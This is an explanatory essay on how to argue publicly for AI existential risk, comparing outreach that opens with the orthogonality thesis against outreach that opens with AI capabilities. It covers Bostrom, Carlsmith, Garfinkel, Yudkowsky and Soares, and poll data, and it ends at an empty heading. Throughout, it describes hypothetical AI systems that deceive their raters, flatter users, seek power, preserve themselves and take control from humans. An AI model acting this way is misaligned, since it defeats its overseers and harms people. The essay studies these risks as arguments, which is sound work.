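# How the public responds to AI risk arguments, and whether outreach should begin with the orthogonality thesis or with AI capabilities

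## The arguments and what each one claims

Outreach about AI risk means explaining to the general public why advanced artificial intelligence might be dangerous and seeking support for measures against the danger. Most of it concerns existential risk (human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future). The researchers and campaigners who do this work disagree about how to begin. Goals-first outreach begins with why a capable AI might not share human values. Its central idea is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence does not guarantee good values. Capability-first outreach begins with how powerful AI is or will soon be, and often with the claim that AI systems are helping to build better ones.

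Both openings belong to a single longer argument, and neither is enough to carry it.

### The chain of premises

In bare outline the argument has four premises:

1. Capability: people will build AI systems that outperform humans at work that brings power, such as science, persuasion and business.
2. Goals: some of those systems will pursue goals that their makers or users did not intend, a fault that researchers call misalignment.
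3. Power: many different goals give such a system reasons to gather resources and influence and to keep itself running.
4. Correction: people may fail to notice the fault, or fail to stop the system, before it is too late.

Joe Carlsmith, in *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, a lecture of March 2022, divided the argument into smaller steps, so a listener can accept one and reject the next. He first claimed that dangerous systems could plausibly become possible within his audience's lifetimes, using 2070 as a marker. Developers would then have strong incentives to build them, and would find it hard to get the objectives right. Some would deploy misaligned systems anyway, causing serious failures. Those failures would grow until humanity as a whole lost power, which would be a catastrophe for the entire future.

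Carlsmith also limited his argument to systems that make plans in pursuit of objectives and understand the world well enough to see how power would serve those objectives. He distinguished misalignment from incompetence by comparing an employee who gives a bad presentation, and so lacks skill, with one who cleverly steals the firm's money, and so has skill but the wrong aim. He also contrasted misalignment with a plane crash, which is terrible but passive, because the wreck does not resist the people clearing it up.

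He described two ways goals could go wrong. First, developers may train a system on a stand-in for what they want, such as a human rating of ten out of ten, and a system much cleverer than its raters could earn that rating by deceiving them. Second, training may select for good behaviour without making good behaviour the system's goal. Evolution similarly selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans value food, sex and status, and use condoms to have sex without reproducing.

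The usual support for the power premise is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) listed five such means: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. An agent can seek these without anything like a survival instinct. Bostrom compared this to people filling out tax returns, which they do to avoid trouble and not because they have a drive to do it. Even a modest goal may not limit an agent's use of resources. An agent with the task of making 32 paperclips could keep using resources to recheck that it had really made 32, as long as it had nothing better to do. Bostrom allowed exceptions, such as an agent whose equally strong rivals had already taken the available resources.

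The opening arguments support different premises in this chain. A capability claim supports the capability premise but not the goals premise. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems, notes that even the term artificial general intelligence is, on most definitions, "a capability claim" with no content about what the system will pursue. Someone who hears only that AI will soon outthink every scientist may reasonably conclude that diseases will soon have cures. The orthogonality thesis gives the goals premise limited support. It removes one reason for dismissing that premise, the belief that great intelligence brings good values with it, but it supplies no mechanism of the kind Carlsmith described. It also has no bearing on timing, so a person can accept it completely and expect no dangerous machine for three hundred years.

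### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that, with minor exceptions, an agent with any level of intelligence could have any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and Bostrom pictured intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph on which each point stands for a possible agent.

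The stock example is an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It bears people no malice, but with enough power it would turn the Earth into paperclips, people included, because human bodies are made of usable matter and humans might interfere. Bostrom's other examples are an AI that counts the grains of sand on Boracay and one that calculates the decimals of pi forever. He argued that intelligent aliens would probably care about food, injury or offspring because they would have evolved, but that a machine need not care about any of these.

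Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defended a narrower version of the thesis. He conceded that the thesis is false if taken literally, because an agent that wants to be much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and an agent whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down cannot function. Setting those cases aside, he claimed that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. In one argument, he imagined an "Oracle", a superintelligent system that only answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. Anyone could connect the Oracle to a less intelligent machine with some goal, however odd. The machine would ask the Oracle which action best served the goal and then take it, so the pair would form a superintelligence with that goal. To deny the thesis, one would have to hold that nobody could ever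 build such an Oracle.

### From possible to likely

Bostrom and Armstrong mainly defend the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is possible. Bostrom noted that his thesis concerns logical possibility and does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice. Armstrong observed that real AI systems will come from particular teams with particular aims and methods, so for designers the thesis is mostly a warning.

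The name "orthogonality thesis" is also used for stronger claims. One is that an AI with goals hostile to human interests is likely. Another is that developers will get such an AI unless they make some special effort to avoid it. Bostrom leaned this way in his conclusion, where he judged that a superintelligence devoted to calculating the decimals of pi would probably be technically easier to build than one that values human welfare. His arguments about possible minds do little to support this engineering claim. Arbital's online reference entry *Orthogonality Thesis* presents the thesis as one that should hold in practice and not merely by definition. Commenters on the post *orthogonality is expensive* complained about the gap between what is possible and what is likely. One called the bare possibility claim trivially true and added that it does not show all goals to be equally likely. Another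 thought that people who predict doom really mean the stronger claim that an ordinary human-made AI will lack recognisably human values.

A speaker can slip from the weak orthogonality thesis to a forecast that AI will kill us without noticing. For example, a speaker might say, "Intelligence does not guarantee kindness. Of all the goals a machine could have, hardly any leave room for us. So if we build one, it will almost certainly kill us." The first sentence is the weak thesis, which is hard to dispute. But getting from there to the forecast requires treating the machine as a random draw from all possible minds, and laboratories do not choose what they build at random.

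*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes a more careful inference. It combines the orthogonality thesis with a default tendency towards power-seeking, and concludes only that people should not be extremely confident, before deploying a very capable agent, that it will not seek power. This is a reason for caution, but it does not establish how large the risk is.

Critics of the stronger claims often grant the weak one. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) accepts that intelligence and values may be separable in theory, but calls the paperclip scenario "highly unrealistic". It argues that intelligence in living things involves values from the start, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. How far this applies to AI depends on whether trained software acquires its values in a similar way. Bostrom assumes that it need not when he contrasts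 the alien with the machine.

### The objection from moral truth

The main philosophical objection challenges even the claim that intelligence and goals are independent. It starts from moral realism, the view that some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone thinks. The objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent should discover moral truths, much as it would discover mathematical ones, and would act on them once it understood them. *Against Coercion* (2026) makes this argument and suggests there is a decent chance that humans and AI would agree about values if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are.

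*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, an online essay, develops the objection through an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about all his future pains except those on Tuesdays, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a pinprick on Wednesday. The essay argues that anyone who reasons well can see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is, and that a mind far beyond any human one would likewise see that paperclips are not worth pursuing. The essay also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who finds it odd that a paperclip maker would master human moral philosophy to deceive people but never apply it to its own directive. He grants that this could happen but denies that it is trivial.

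Bostrom had used the same Tuesday example to reach the opposite conclusion. He argued that the man may be irrational in some fuller sense of the word but can still plan and predict superbly, which is what makes an agent powerful. Even if moral facts exist, and even if nobody could fully grasp them without being motivated by them, a machine might lack the faculty needed to grasp them, or it might have a standing desire strong enough to override any other motivation. Armstrong added that a group that wants a superintelligence with immoral goals, and suspects that intelligence tends to improve morals, will try everything it knows to prevent that improvement. The objection succeeds only if every such attempt fails.

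Much of this disagreement depends on the difference between moral competence and moral motivation, which people often conflate. Moral competence is knowing what people consider right and wrong and predicting the moral effects of actions. Moral motivation is caring about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. There is already good evidence that AI systems have moral competence. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites research that found consistently high moral understanding in language models, and argues that this makes them much less prone to exploit a badly worded instruction. This weakens the older concern that a machine would cause a catastrophe by taking an order too literally. It does not settle whether a machine that knows an act is wrong will refrain from it, and skilled deception also requires moral knowledge.

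Bostrom's reply defeats the claim that a superintelligence must be good, but it is weaker against the claim that one would probably be good, since it shows only that exceptions could exist. The objection is also less reassuring than it seems. On the view in *Against Coercion*, a truly moral AI would follow the objective values whether or not its designers liked them, and *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* accepts that if killing everyone were objectively good, people ought not to resist. That essay puts moral realism at about 85% likely and the orthogonality thesis at close to an even chance, and still gives AI about an 8% chance of ending humanity.

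### What else a prediction of catastrophe needs

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Oxford institute where Bostrom and Armstrong also worked, held nearly the opposite combination of views. In an interview by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he rejected the common objection that a machine clever enough to turn people into paperclips would be clever enough not to. He agreed that a system could in principle pursue a bizarre goal very effectively, but he had doubts about what follows from that.

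One doubt was that developers can separate a system's goals from its abilities in practice. Garfinkel thought the two mostly take shape together, whereas talk of orthogonality suggests that developers build an ever more intelligent machine and must separately work out what goals to give it before a deadline. For example, a house-cleaning robot rewarded for removing dust would soon, in training, tear open sofa cushions and throw away dusty heirlooms. Its makers would have to find a better way of conveying what they want before they had a product they could sell. On this view, slow progress on goals delays capable systems, while in the classic story capabilities advance anyway and the work on goals may not be finished in time.

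He also doubted that counting possible designs can show what a technology will be like. Most conceivable ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, because only one arrangement has every window shut, but that is no reason to predict that airlines will fly with open windows. Forecasting what a technology will be like requires studying the process that produces it and asking whether that process favours safe designs.

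In a later written discussion, *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel gave two further conditions for an accidental catastrophe. Training methods that seemed promising would have to produce systems willing to kill everyone, and people would have to overlook the fault until they had made such a system. He doubted both, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at 0.1 to 1 per cent, which he considered more than enough to justify a lot of work and concern.

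Wei Dai objected that if goals and abilities do develop together, that could be worse, because people might know exactly which goals they want and find that their methods can only produce machines with different ones. Another participant pointed out that a system might look well behaved while it is weaker than its makers, because no training exercise can reproduce the situation of being the most powerful agent on Earth. Garfinkel's answer relied on gradual progress, with countless training runs over several years and many small mishaps to learn from. He accepted that a sudden jump in ability would raise the risk. His estimate dates from 2020, before chatbots had a mass audience, and later events can test the claim that people would notice warning signs in time.

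In outreach, therefore, the orthogonality thesis can answer an objection but cannot make the case for AI risk by itself. According to a note on its online draft, Armstrong's paper *General purpose intelligence* targets the instinct that a smart enough AI would work out the right morality and all would be well, and is meant mainly for philosophers. A speaker who opens with the thesis will help listeners who have that instinct, though experiments are needed to show how many do. For everyone else, the speaker will have spent the first minutes refuting a view those listeners did not hold, and will still have to explain why training would go wrong, why oversight would fail and why any of it is urgent.

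### Capability claims and present-harm claims

Capability-first outreach covers several kinds of statement, so it needs its own definitions. A near-term capability claim describes what AI systems can do now or will be able to do within a few years, such as "AI can make a video of a politician that most viewers will take for real." In his interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel used fake video as an example of something AI can do and an unaided human brain cannot.

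A self-improvement claim is a capability claim about building AI itself. "AI systems write much of the code that goes into the next generation of AI systems" is a mild example, and "within three years AI will design its successors with no human help" is a strong one. In the mild case, people still choose the direction and can stop. Carlsmith had the strong case in mind when he listed, among the ways to stay safe, preventing a system from enhancing its own abilities, for instance by launching a new training run. Like other capability claims, self-improvement claims support the capability premise, but they also bear on correction. If each generation arrives faster than the last, people have less time to find a fault before it matters. Self-improvement claims bear on goals only when combined with instrumental convergence, the thesis that certain means, including becoming more intelligent and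 keeping one's present goals, serve almost any end.

Present-harm claims are about damage that AI does now or soon, such as "companies are replacing call-centre staff with AI" or "chatbots are giving dangerous advice to children". They are easy to mistake for near-term capability claims because both concern the present or the next few years, both sound concrete compared with talk of superintelligence, and people describe both as "near-term" risks. A single news story often contains both. For example, the report of a bank customer who lost her savings to a cloned voice contains a capability claim, that machines can imitate voices, and a present-harm claim, that somebody got hurt.

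Capability and present harm don't always occur together. A system that proves difficult theorems is very capable and harms no one, while a self-driving car that veers off the road, Garfinkel's example of a danger unrelated to misalignment, does harm because it isn't capable enough. The difference matters when researchers compare messages. If a text about lost jobs moves readers more than a text about extinction, that result favours talking about present harm. It is weak evidence about whether to open with the power of AI, and weaker evidence about whether to open with self-improvement, since the text about jobs may have mentioned neither. A claim about present harm supports the argument about existential risk only indirectly, by showing that companies and governments were slow to correct a much simpler problem.

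### Four outcomes and how to measure them

Speakers and researchers also define success differently. The goal may be for people to understand an argument, believe it, become concerned or support a policy, and testing each outcome requires a different kind of question.

| Outcome | What it means | How a researcher can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The person can say what the argument claims | Questions with right and wrong answers, or a request to restate the argument in one's own words |
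| Belief | The person thinks the claim is true | A scale of agreement, or an estimate of probability |
| Concern | The claim worries the person | A rating of worry, or a ranking of AI among other problems |
| Support | The person wants something done | Approval of a named measure, or an act such as signing a petition or giving money |

To find out whether an argument changes any of these, researchers can question the same people before and after they see it, or assign people at random to different texts and compare their answers. A survey that compares reactions to different texts is called a message test. In a dial test, members of a focus group turn a dial to record their reactions while a message plays. The readings show how favorably people react at each moment, but indicate very little about whether they understand the message. People can approve of a law in a survey without giving anything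 up, so an act such as a donation is better evidence of support.

An argument that succeeds on one outcome may fail on the next. A student can explain the paperclip example perfectly and still think it absurd. Someone else may be frightened by it but conclude that the danger comes from stupid machines, which is the opposite of the intended lesson. Garfinkel, who understood the classic arguments as well as almost anyone, found them largely unconvincing and put the risk at no more than one in a hundred, but still supported work on AI safety.

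## The dispute among advocates over where to begin

People who worry about AI have argued for years about how to explain the danger to the public. Most of this debate has taken place on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, websites where they mainly write for each other. It reached a wider audience in September 2025, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

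Advocates argue mostly from their own conversations, which can show how an explanation fails but not which opening works best. A conversation may go badly because of the speaker's tone or the listener's mood, regardless of which argument came first.

### Strange premises and plain ones

In 2022 a newcomer to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, described how the standard introductions to AI risk had put them off. They first read about the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that turns everything into paperclips, and then about the intelligence explosion, in which an AI keeps getting better at improving itself until it far exceeds human abilities. Both scenarios seemed stupid because they were so remote from anything the newcomer knew, and the newcomer stopped reading without weighing the arguments for them.

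This story counts against both openings. Advocates who think abstract talk about goals puts people off can cite the newcomer's reaction to the paperclip maximiser, the standard example of the orthogonality thesis. But the newcomer was equally put off by the idea of AI building better AI, which in its strongest form is the intelligence explosion.

The newcomer thought that advocates had been following a sensible principle, that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Advocates therefore announce a catastrophe and then explain in detail how it could happen, but most listeners leave before the explanation.

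A blog post later persuaded the newcomer to take the subject seriously. The post left out three common parts of the argument: self-replicating nanotechnology, recursive self-improvement and a superhuman ability to manipulate people. It relied instead on an AI's fast reactions, perfect memory and superior planning. People already know that computers are fast and store a lot of data, and they have heard that computers beat the best players at chess and Go.

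In the discussion that followed, the blogger said his approach was based on the rule that an argument's premises have to be more plausible than its conclusion. He compared people who dismiss AI risk with people who dismiss homeopathy without reading its journals. Telling such people to read a book on nanotechnology is no use, because they won't read a book to check a claim they already find absurd.

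The rule has a basis in probability. If a conclusion follows from several premises, the argument shows that the conclusion is at least as probable as all of the premises being true together. That joint probability cannot be higher than the probability of the least likely premise. For example, suppose a listener gives these probabilities:

- 50 per cent that people will build machines smarter than themselves
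- 10 per cent that those machines will improve themselves in a sudden explosion
- 40 per cent that such machines would be destructive

If the three claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 2 per cent. Without the explosion, it is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent. A participant in an older LessWrong discussion used this kind of reasoning to argue that advocates should leave the explosion out at first and could bring it in later to explain why the danger might be worse than the listener had already accepted.

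Leaving out a premise causes a problem if the rest of the argument depends on it. A sudden explosion would give people no time to notice and correct a fault, so a listener who expects slow progress may reasonably lower the 40 per cent as well. Another participant in the same discussion thought a sudden explosion much more likely than a slow one, and wanted a vivid story to make people imagine something fast and brutal.

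Premises can also become more plausible over time. Self-improvement seemed absurd to the newcomer in 2022, but AI companies now warn about it. A researcher who spoke about AI risk on Czech radio and television found that, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, he no longer had to justify the idea that AI could become powerful.

The blogger's approach is a modest form of capability-first outreach, but it still needs a premise about goals. His plain premises about speed, memory and planning explain why a hostile machine would be hard to defeat, but not why it would be hostile.

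### The case for starting with goals

Supporters of goals-first outreach worry that simple talk about powerful machines makes people fear the wrong thing. In 2025 a LessWrong commenter described trying to explain AI risk to his father. He began with misaligned AI, the limits of current alignment methods, and the unintended consequences of large-scale optimisation. His father concluded that giving powerful tools to people whose values differ from one's own is risky but does not threaten humanity's existence.

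The father had heard a warning about misuse. His son then explained that the AI itself could have goals that conflict with human values, even if nobody involved meant any harm. He compared this to building a highway over an anthill, where the builders don't hate the ants but don't care about them either. The commenter said this helped.

The commenter inferred that short versions of the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence explain the risk better than metaphors that are futuristic or treat machines as people. He added that analogies work best when they support a precise idea. His story supports this only in part, because an abstract explanation had failed and an analogy succeeded. The anthill also illustrates indifference, and it works only if the listener already accepts that a machine could be as far above people as road builders are above ants. He did not report whether his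 father came to see the risk as existential.

The first attempt is more informative than the second. The father thought of AI as a tool, and a tool has no goals apart from its user's. A speaker who describes only what AI can do may not change that view, and the listener will then worry about criminals and dictators misusing it.

Some people who accept the orthogonality thesis have advised against using that name with outsiders. One LessWrong commenter thought "orthogonality" sounded like a claim that intelligence and values are completely independent, which might lead people to dismiss the whole argument. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* (2022) accuses advocates of a "motte and bailey", in which they argue as if an unfriendly AI were likely but, when challenged, claim only that one is possible. A listener who notices the switch has good reason to distrust the speaker.

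### How Yudkowsky and Soares argue

Yudkowsky and Soares put the argument about goals at the centre of their book, but they open with a parable about the power of intelligence, which Scott Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* (2025). In the parable, several gods compete to make their own species dominant. The god of the early humans says it has nearly won, which baffles the others because its creatures have no claws, armour or poison. The god replies that they have brains, and that in two million years they will walk on the Moon.

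*IABIED Book Review*, a long assessment on LessWrong, divides the book's argument into four claims: intelligence is extremely powerful, people will probably create superintelligent AI in the near future, aligning it with human values is extremely difficult, and a misaligned superintelligence would cause human extinction. The first two claims concern capability, and the third introduces the AI's goals.

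*Orthogonality*, a page in the book's online supplement, presents the orthogonality thesis as an answer to the intuition that it would be stupid for a superintelligence to pursue something people find pointless. It asks readers to imagine a person who must sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family. That person can work out how to make cubes efficiently, and won't give up because cubes are boring. If one mind can do those calculations for money, another mind could have the same calculations directly controlling its actions. Such a machine could "ace a written exam on ethics" and still do nothing except make cubes.

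Like Bostrom, they separate the thesis from the question of how hard it is to give an AI a particular goal. They expect AI to have bad goals for a separate reason, based on how companies train it. They make that argument in chapter 4, which is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For", according to *Resources for Chapter 4*.

Another page of the supplement illustrates the training argument with an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might come to like moving its arm in smooth patterns, seeing bright colours, or getting approving looks from its owner. Any of these would get the barn painted, so the owner cannot tell from the painting which preference the AI has acquired. If the AI became much more intelligent, it might satisfy the same preference in a way that has nothing to do with barns.

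Yudkowsky and Soares support this with a comparison to evolution, as Carlsmith did. Sperm and egg banks gave people a chance to have hundreds of offspring, but few rushed to use them. In an online poll, Yudkowsky and Soares asked more than 1,500 people whether they would pay a dollar for a million children around the world to be born with one of their chromosomes. This is genetically equivalent to having about 21,739 children, yet 48.9 per cent declined. They warn against taking the poll too seriously, partly because Yudkowsky's followers are not typical of the public.

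*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* applies the argument to chatbots, which readers may have used. Squirrels hoard nuts by instinct, without planning to survive the winter and reproduce. Training has often rewarded chatbots for flattering users, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the chatbots have acquired something like an instinct to flatter. The training data does not clearly distinguish between helping people and getting them to say they have been helped. This example has an advantage over paperclips in outreach because readers can recognise flattery without imagining a superintelligence.

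The danger still depends on what a more powerful system would do with such a preference. Alexander retells the book's example of Mink, a chatbot whose makers train it to keep users engaged. In the simplest version, a superintelligent Mink puts people in cages and makes them chat and express delight all day. In another, it prefers artificial chat partners and kills all humans. Yudkowsky and Soares add complications to show how far a goal could drift from what its makers intended. Readers who accept that chatbots flatter people would still need much more persuading to accept that a superintelligent one would cage them.

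The page *Instrumental Convergence* compares AI systems to drivers, who have different destinations but almost all need fuel. It attributes the danger to indifference rather than malice, as the commenter did with the anthill.

An earlier post on the blog Cold Takes, *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, also starts from training by trial and error. Its example is an AI assistant asked to get a great television at a great price. To do this well, the assistant may have to negotiate with and even manipulate other people. An AI that is good at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal is more dangerous if the goal turns out to be wrong.

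The orthogonality thesis provokes the objection that intelligence brings goodness. Few people who hear the training argument will raise that objection, but they may well say that developers should train the system better. Some critics think training resembles animal breeding more than natural selection, because developers deliberately choose which behaviour to encourage. People breeding animals for friendliness would probably get friendly ones.

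A MIRI employee answered this objection with the example of tigers, which are bright orange. Many of their prey cannot easily tell orange from green, so natural selection did not make tigers green. Developers can likewise correct only the faults their tests detect. This is a good reply, but it shows only that some faults could remain, not that they would be fatal.

*IABIED Book Review* offers an experimental example that it says the book does not use. In 2022 researchers trained an AI to collect a coin that was always at the end of a video game level. When they moved the coin to random places, the AI still ran to the end and rarely collected it. This short example shows how a system can learn the wrong goal while performing perfectly in training. It also suggests a remedy, varying where the coin appears, so a speaker who uses it should be ready to explain why that might not be enough for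 a superintelligence.

### Blunt warnings and what readers take from them

Yudkowsky and Soares also disagree with other advocates about how strongly to state the conclusion. When Alexander was making grants for AI safety work, he asked MIRI what it offered that other groups did not, and MIRI said it offered moral clarity. MIRI wants an immediate ban on research that makes AI more capable. More moderate advocates, including Alexander, think the risk is lower and prefer gradual measures, which they think keep them on good terms with companies and governments. Each side believes its position and also thinks its message is better public relations.

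Soares defended bluntness in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). In his experience, listeners react to whether a speaker seems ashamed of a belief, and they are more likely to take the threat from AI seriously if advocates act as if it is obviously serious. A critic on LessWrong agreed that confidence helps but thought it a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when it isn't obvious to the audience. In *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (2025), Albergotti asked Yudkowsky about sounding alarmist, and Yudkowsky answered that it might turn some people off but that somebody had to say what was happening.

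Several reviewers thought the book's argument was missing steps, which confidence cannot replace. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found the book more accessible than its authors' earlier writing but less coherent, and said it did not fully explain its premises. A Lawfare review called the central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* dismissed the argument as "a daisy chain of thought experiments". These reviewers had read the whole book, so someone who hears a two-minute version has even more reason to think that steps are missing.

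Others who retold the book's argument chose their own starting points. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) opens with AI's progress from fumbling at basic reasoning to drafting legal briefs and solving advanced mathematics problems. The physician Mark Huntington's review for family doctors, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, begins with people using AI to develop more advanced AI. By contrast, the political scientist Yascha Mounk's interview with Soares started with the prediction that everybody would die, then turned to the idea that companies grow AI rather than build it. Two of these three retellings put capability first, which shows that the argument can be made in a different order.

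### The case for starting with capability

Seth Herd's *Simpler explanations of AGI risk* (2023) is a template for casual conversations with people who don't want a half-hour explanation. It opens with the question "If we make something smarter than us, why wouldn't it become our overlord?" Herd then predicts that people will make AI smarter than themselves, and that by default it will treat humans the way humans have treated the species they accidentally wiped out. He suggests that the speaker can stop there with some listeners.

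For the rest, Herd adds that such an AI would be less like a tool and more like a new species with its own goals. He describes what AI could do in 2023 only after this, when GPT-4 was passing some exams and programmers were improving its results by telling it to check its reasoning. He then argues that there is no good reason to expect a smarter AI to be nice, and that nobody knows how to make it nice. He ends by saying that humanity isn't doomed but needs to solve the problem quickly.

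A speaker today would need newer examples, but the order of the template is still useful. Herd opens with power and brings in goals almost at once, because his argument depends on them. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, reduces the case for existential risk to two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. A speaker who talks only about power leaves out the second premise.

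That gap leads to the main objection to capability-first outreach, which is that if AI is a tool, making it more powerful makes it more useful. Herd responds by comparing advanced AI to a new species and denying that it will be a tool, but he gives no argument for this. One LessWrong commenter suggested a more gradual way to move people from the idea of a tool to the idea of a danger. The commenter argued that tools sometimes let people interfere with things they don't understand, which is a common way to get killed, and that here the poorly understood thing is intelligence itself. Many people already accept that they shouldn't play with things they don't understand, so this version meets the blogger's rule about plausible premises.

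Advocates often say that humans may soon stand in relation to AI as chimpanzees or orangutans now stand in relation to humans. In a discussion of one such comparison, a commenter predicted that some people would reply that orangutans can't invent humans. Another commenter thought this reply was fair, because companies design and train AI, whereas no ape designed or trained the first people. The comparison shows that intelligence can bring power over others, but it cannot show how a machine will behave after training.

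Opening with AI's power may also encourage the wrong people. Those who want to be first to build a superintelligence and those who want to prevent one agree that it may come soon and would be enormously powerful. The researcher who gave the Czech interviews thought that Elon Musk's fears about safety, which helped lead to the founding of OpenAI, had probably done more to speed up AI than everyone who advocated for faster progress. A listener who hears only about power could conclude that they should build a superintelligence before a rival does.

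Herd gave as much attention to manner as to content. He advised speakers not to argue, not to get drawn into details such as the meaning of "smarter", and not to press for agreement on the spot. He feared that AI risk would become as politically divided as climate change. One reader replied that people become fatalistic when they hear about a problem but not what they can do about it. Herd agreed that helplessness was a problem but wanted to keep requests for action separate from the argument, because people resist beliefs that would require them to change their lives. He said he was no expert at persuasion and had low certainty in all of this advice.

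### What a listener has to accept

All the openings require some background, and there may not be time to provide it. A reply to the post *Adumbrations on AGI from an outsider* argues that some true claims have no explanation that is both short and convincing. A short explanation leaves reasonable objections unanswered, while a long one teaches the listener so much that they are no longer a layperson. A drama teacher who also hosts trivia nights guessed that about ten of the hundred or so people he dealt with regularly would understand a set of simplified AI risk arguments if they paid attention for 20 seconds.

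The openings also differ in what may sound strange and which objection is likely to follow. The objections in the table are inferences from the written debate.

| Opening | What may sound strange | What it supports | Likely next objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality thesis | A brilliant machine with a pointless goal | The possibility of bad goals | Why would anyone build that? |
| Flaws in training | A program that wants something | The likelihood of bad goals | Then train it better |
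| Growing power of AI | A machine that outthinks everybody | Capability | Then it will be more useful |
| Speed, memory and planning | Very little | Capability | My computer has those, and it does what I tell it |

The best place to begin depends on what the listener doubts. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* calls people "why-skeptics" if they accept that AI may become superintelligent but expect it to be friendly, obedient or harmless. Starting with the orthogonality thesis suits them better than it suits people who doubt that superintelligence is coming.

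Advocates disagree about which claim people doubt most. *IABIED Book Review* concentrates on the claim that alignment is difficult, since sophisticated critics contest it most. Alexander noted that Yudkowsky and Soares also put most of their effort into this step, but asked whether it is the one most people doubt. The two positions are compatible, because critics who have studied the subject may accept that AI will be powerful and argue about its goals, while members of the public may never have considered that it could be powerful.

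Alexander also suggested that the real obstacle may be how people treat alarming warnings in general, rather than any of the argument's premises. People hear many warnings that would change everything if true, such as falling sperm counts or the death of the bees. They cannot investigate them all, and believing them would be inconvenient, so they wait for firmer evidence. If asked to justify this, they give a bad argument, such as that nothing can ever happen for the first time. He thought this habit had often served people well, as with many failed predictions of disaster, but had left them unprepared for COVID-19. On his account, a convincing case might have to explain why AI deserves more attention than other speculative dangers, which neither of the rival openings does.

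### The same pitch in two orders

The effect of order is easier to see when the words stay the same. Here is a 100-word pitch that starts with goals:

> A clever machine need not care about people. Companies train AI by rewarding behaviour that looks right, so it may end up with goals that nobody chose. It could understand our values perfectly and still not share them. AI systems already draft legal briefs and solve advanced mathematics problems. Companies are now trying to build systems that outperform people at every mental task, including the design of better AI. A system with that much ability and the wrong goals could take control from us and keep it. Governments should forbid companies from building systems this capable until somebody can make them safe.

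And here are the same sentences with capability first:

> AI systems already draft legal briefs and solve advanced mathematics problems. Companies are now trying to build systems that outperform people at every mental task, including the design of better AI. Companies train AI by rewarding behaviour that looks right, so it may end up with goals that nobody chose. A clever machine could understand our values perfectly without sharing them or caring about people. A system with that much ability and the wrong goals could take control from us and keep it. Governments should forbid companies from building one until somebody can make it safe.

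A person who hears the goals-first version is likely to object that a computer program doesn't want anything. The speaker's next sentences, about legal briefs and mathematics, do not answer this objection and may strengthen it, because the listener can think of a program that drafts legal briefs as a tool.

A listener who hears the capability-first version will probably object first that such systems sound useful, perhaps for curing diseases. In this version, the advocate's next sentence answers that objection directly by warning that a clever machine need not care about people. The listener may still object that programs don't want anything, but by then the listener knows why the answer to that objection matters.

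Order matters more if the listener stops paying attention early. At 150 words a minute, a speaker says about 50 words in 20 seconds, or half of the pitch. In that time, the goals-first listener hears the whole argument about goals and learns that AI can draft legal briefs, but not that companies are trying to build something superhuman. The capability-first listener hears that companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people and that a clever machine won't necessarily care about them, but misses most of the explanation of how training could go wrong.

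These advantages disappear for a listener who believes that great intelligence brings good values. To that person, a machine that outperforms people at every mental task may sound wiser than people and therefore safer. A speaker who starts with capabilities has then made the machine more appealing before giving any reason to fear it, and has only one sentence to correct that impression, the one saying that a machine can understand values without sharing them.

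## What the public already believes, according to polls

Where outreach should begin depends on what listeners already accept, and polls can check some of the advocates' guesses about that. The research group Rethink Priorities (2023) surveyed 2,444 American adults online a few months after ChatGPT's release and weighted their answers to match the national population. About 67 per cent thought it at least moderately likely that AI would eventually become more intelligent than people, and only 15 per cent thought it not at all likely. But when the same people were asked to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, about 4 per cent chose AI and 42 per cent chose nuclear war. Climate change, asteroids and pandemics also ranked above AI.

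In 2023 most Americans accepted the capability premise, at least for the long run, but very few named AI as the most likely cause of human extinction. Asking for only the most likely cause misses some concern about AI, because someone who thinks AI is dangerous but nuclear war slightly more so would choose nuclear war. When Rethink Priorities asked about AI directly, 22 per cent thought it was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years, and 9 per cent within ten years.

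### Present and future abilities

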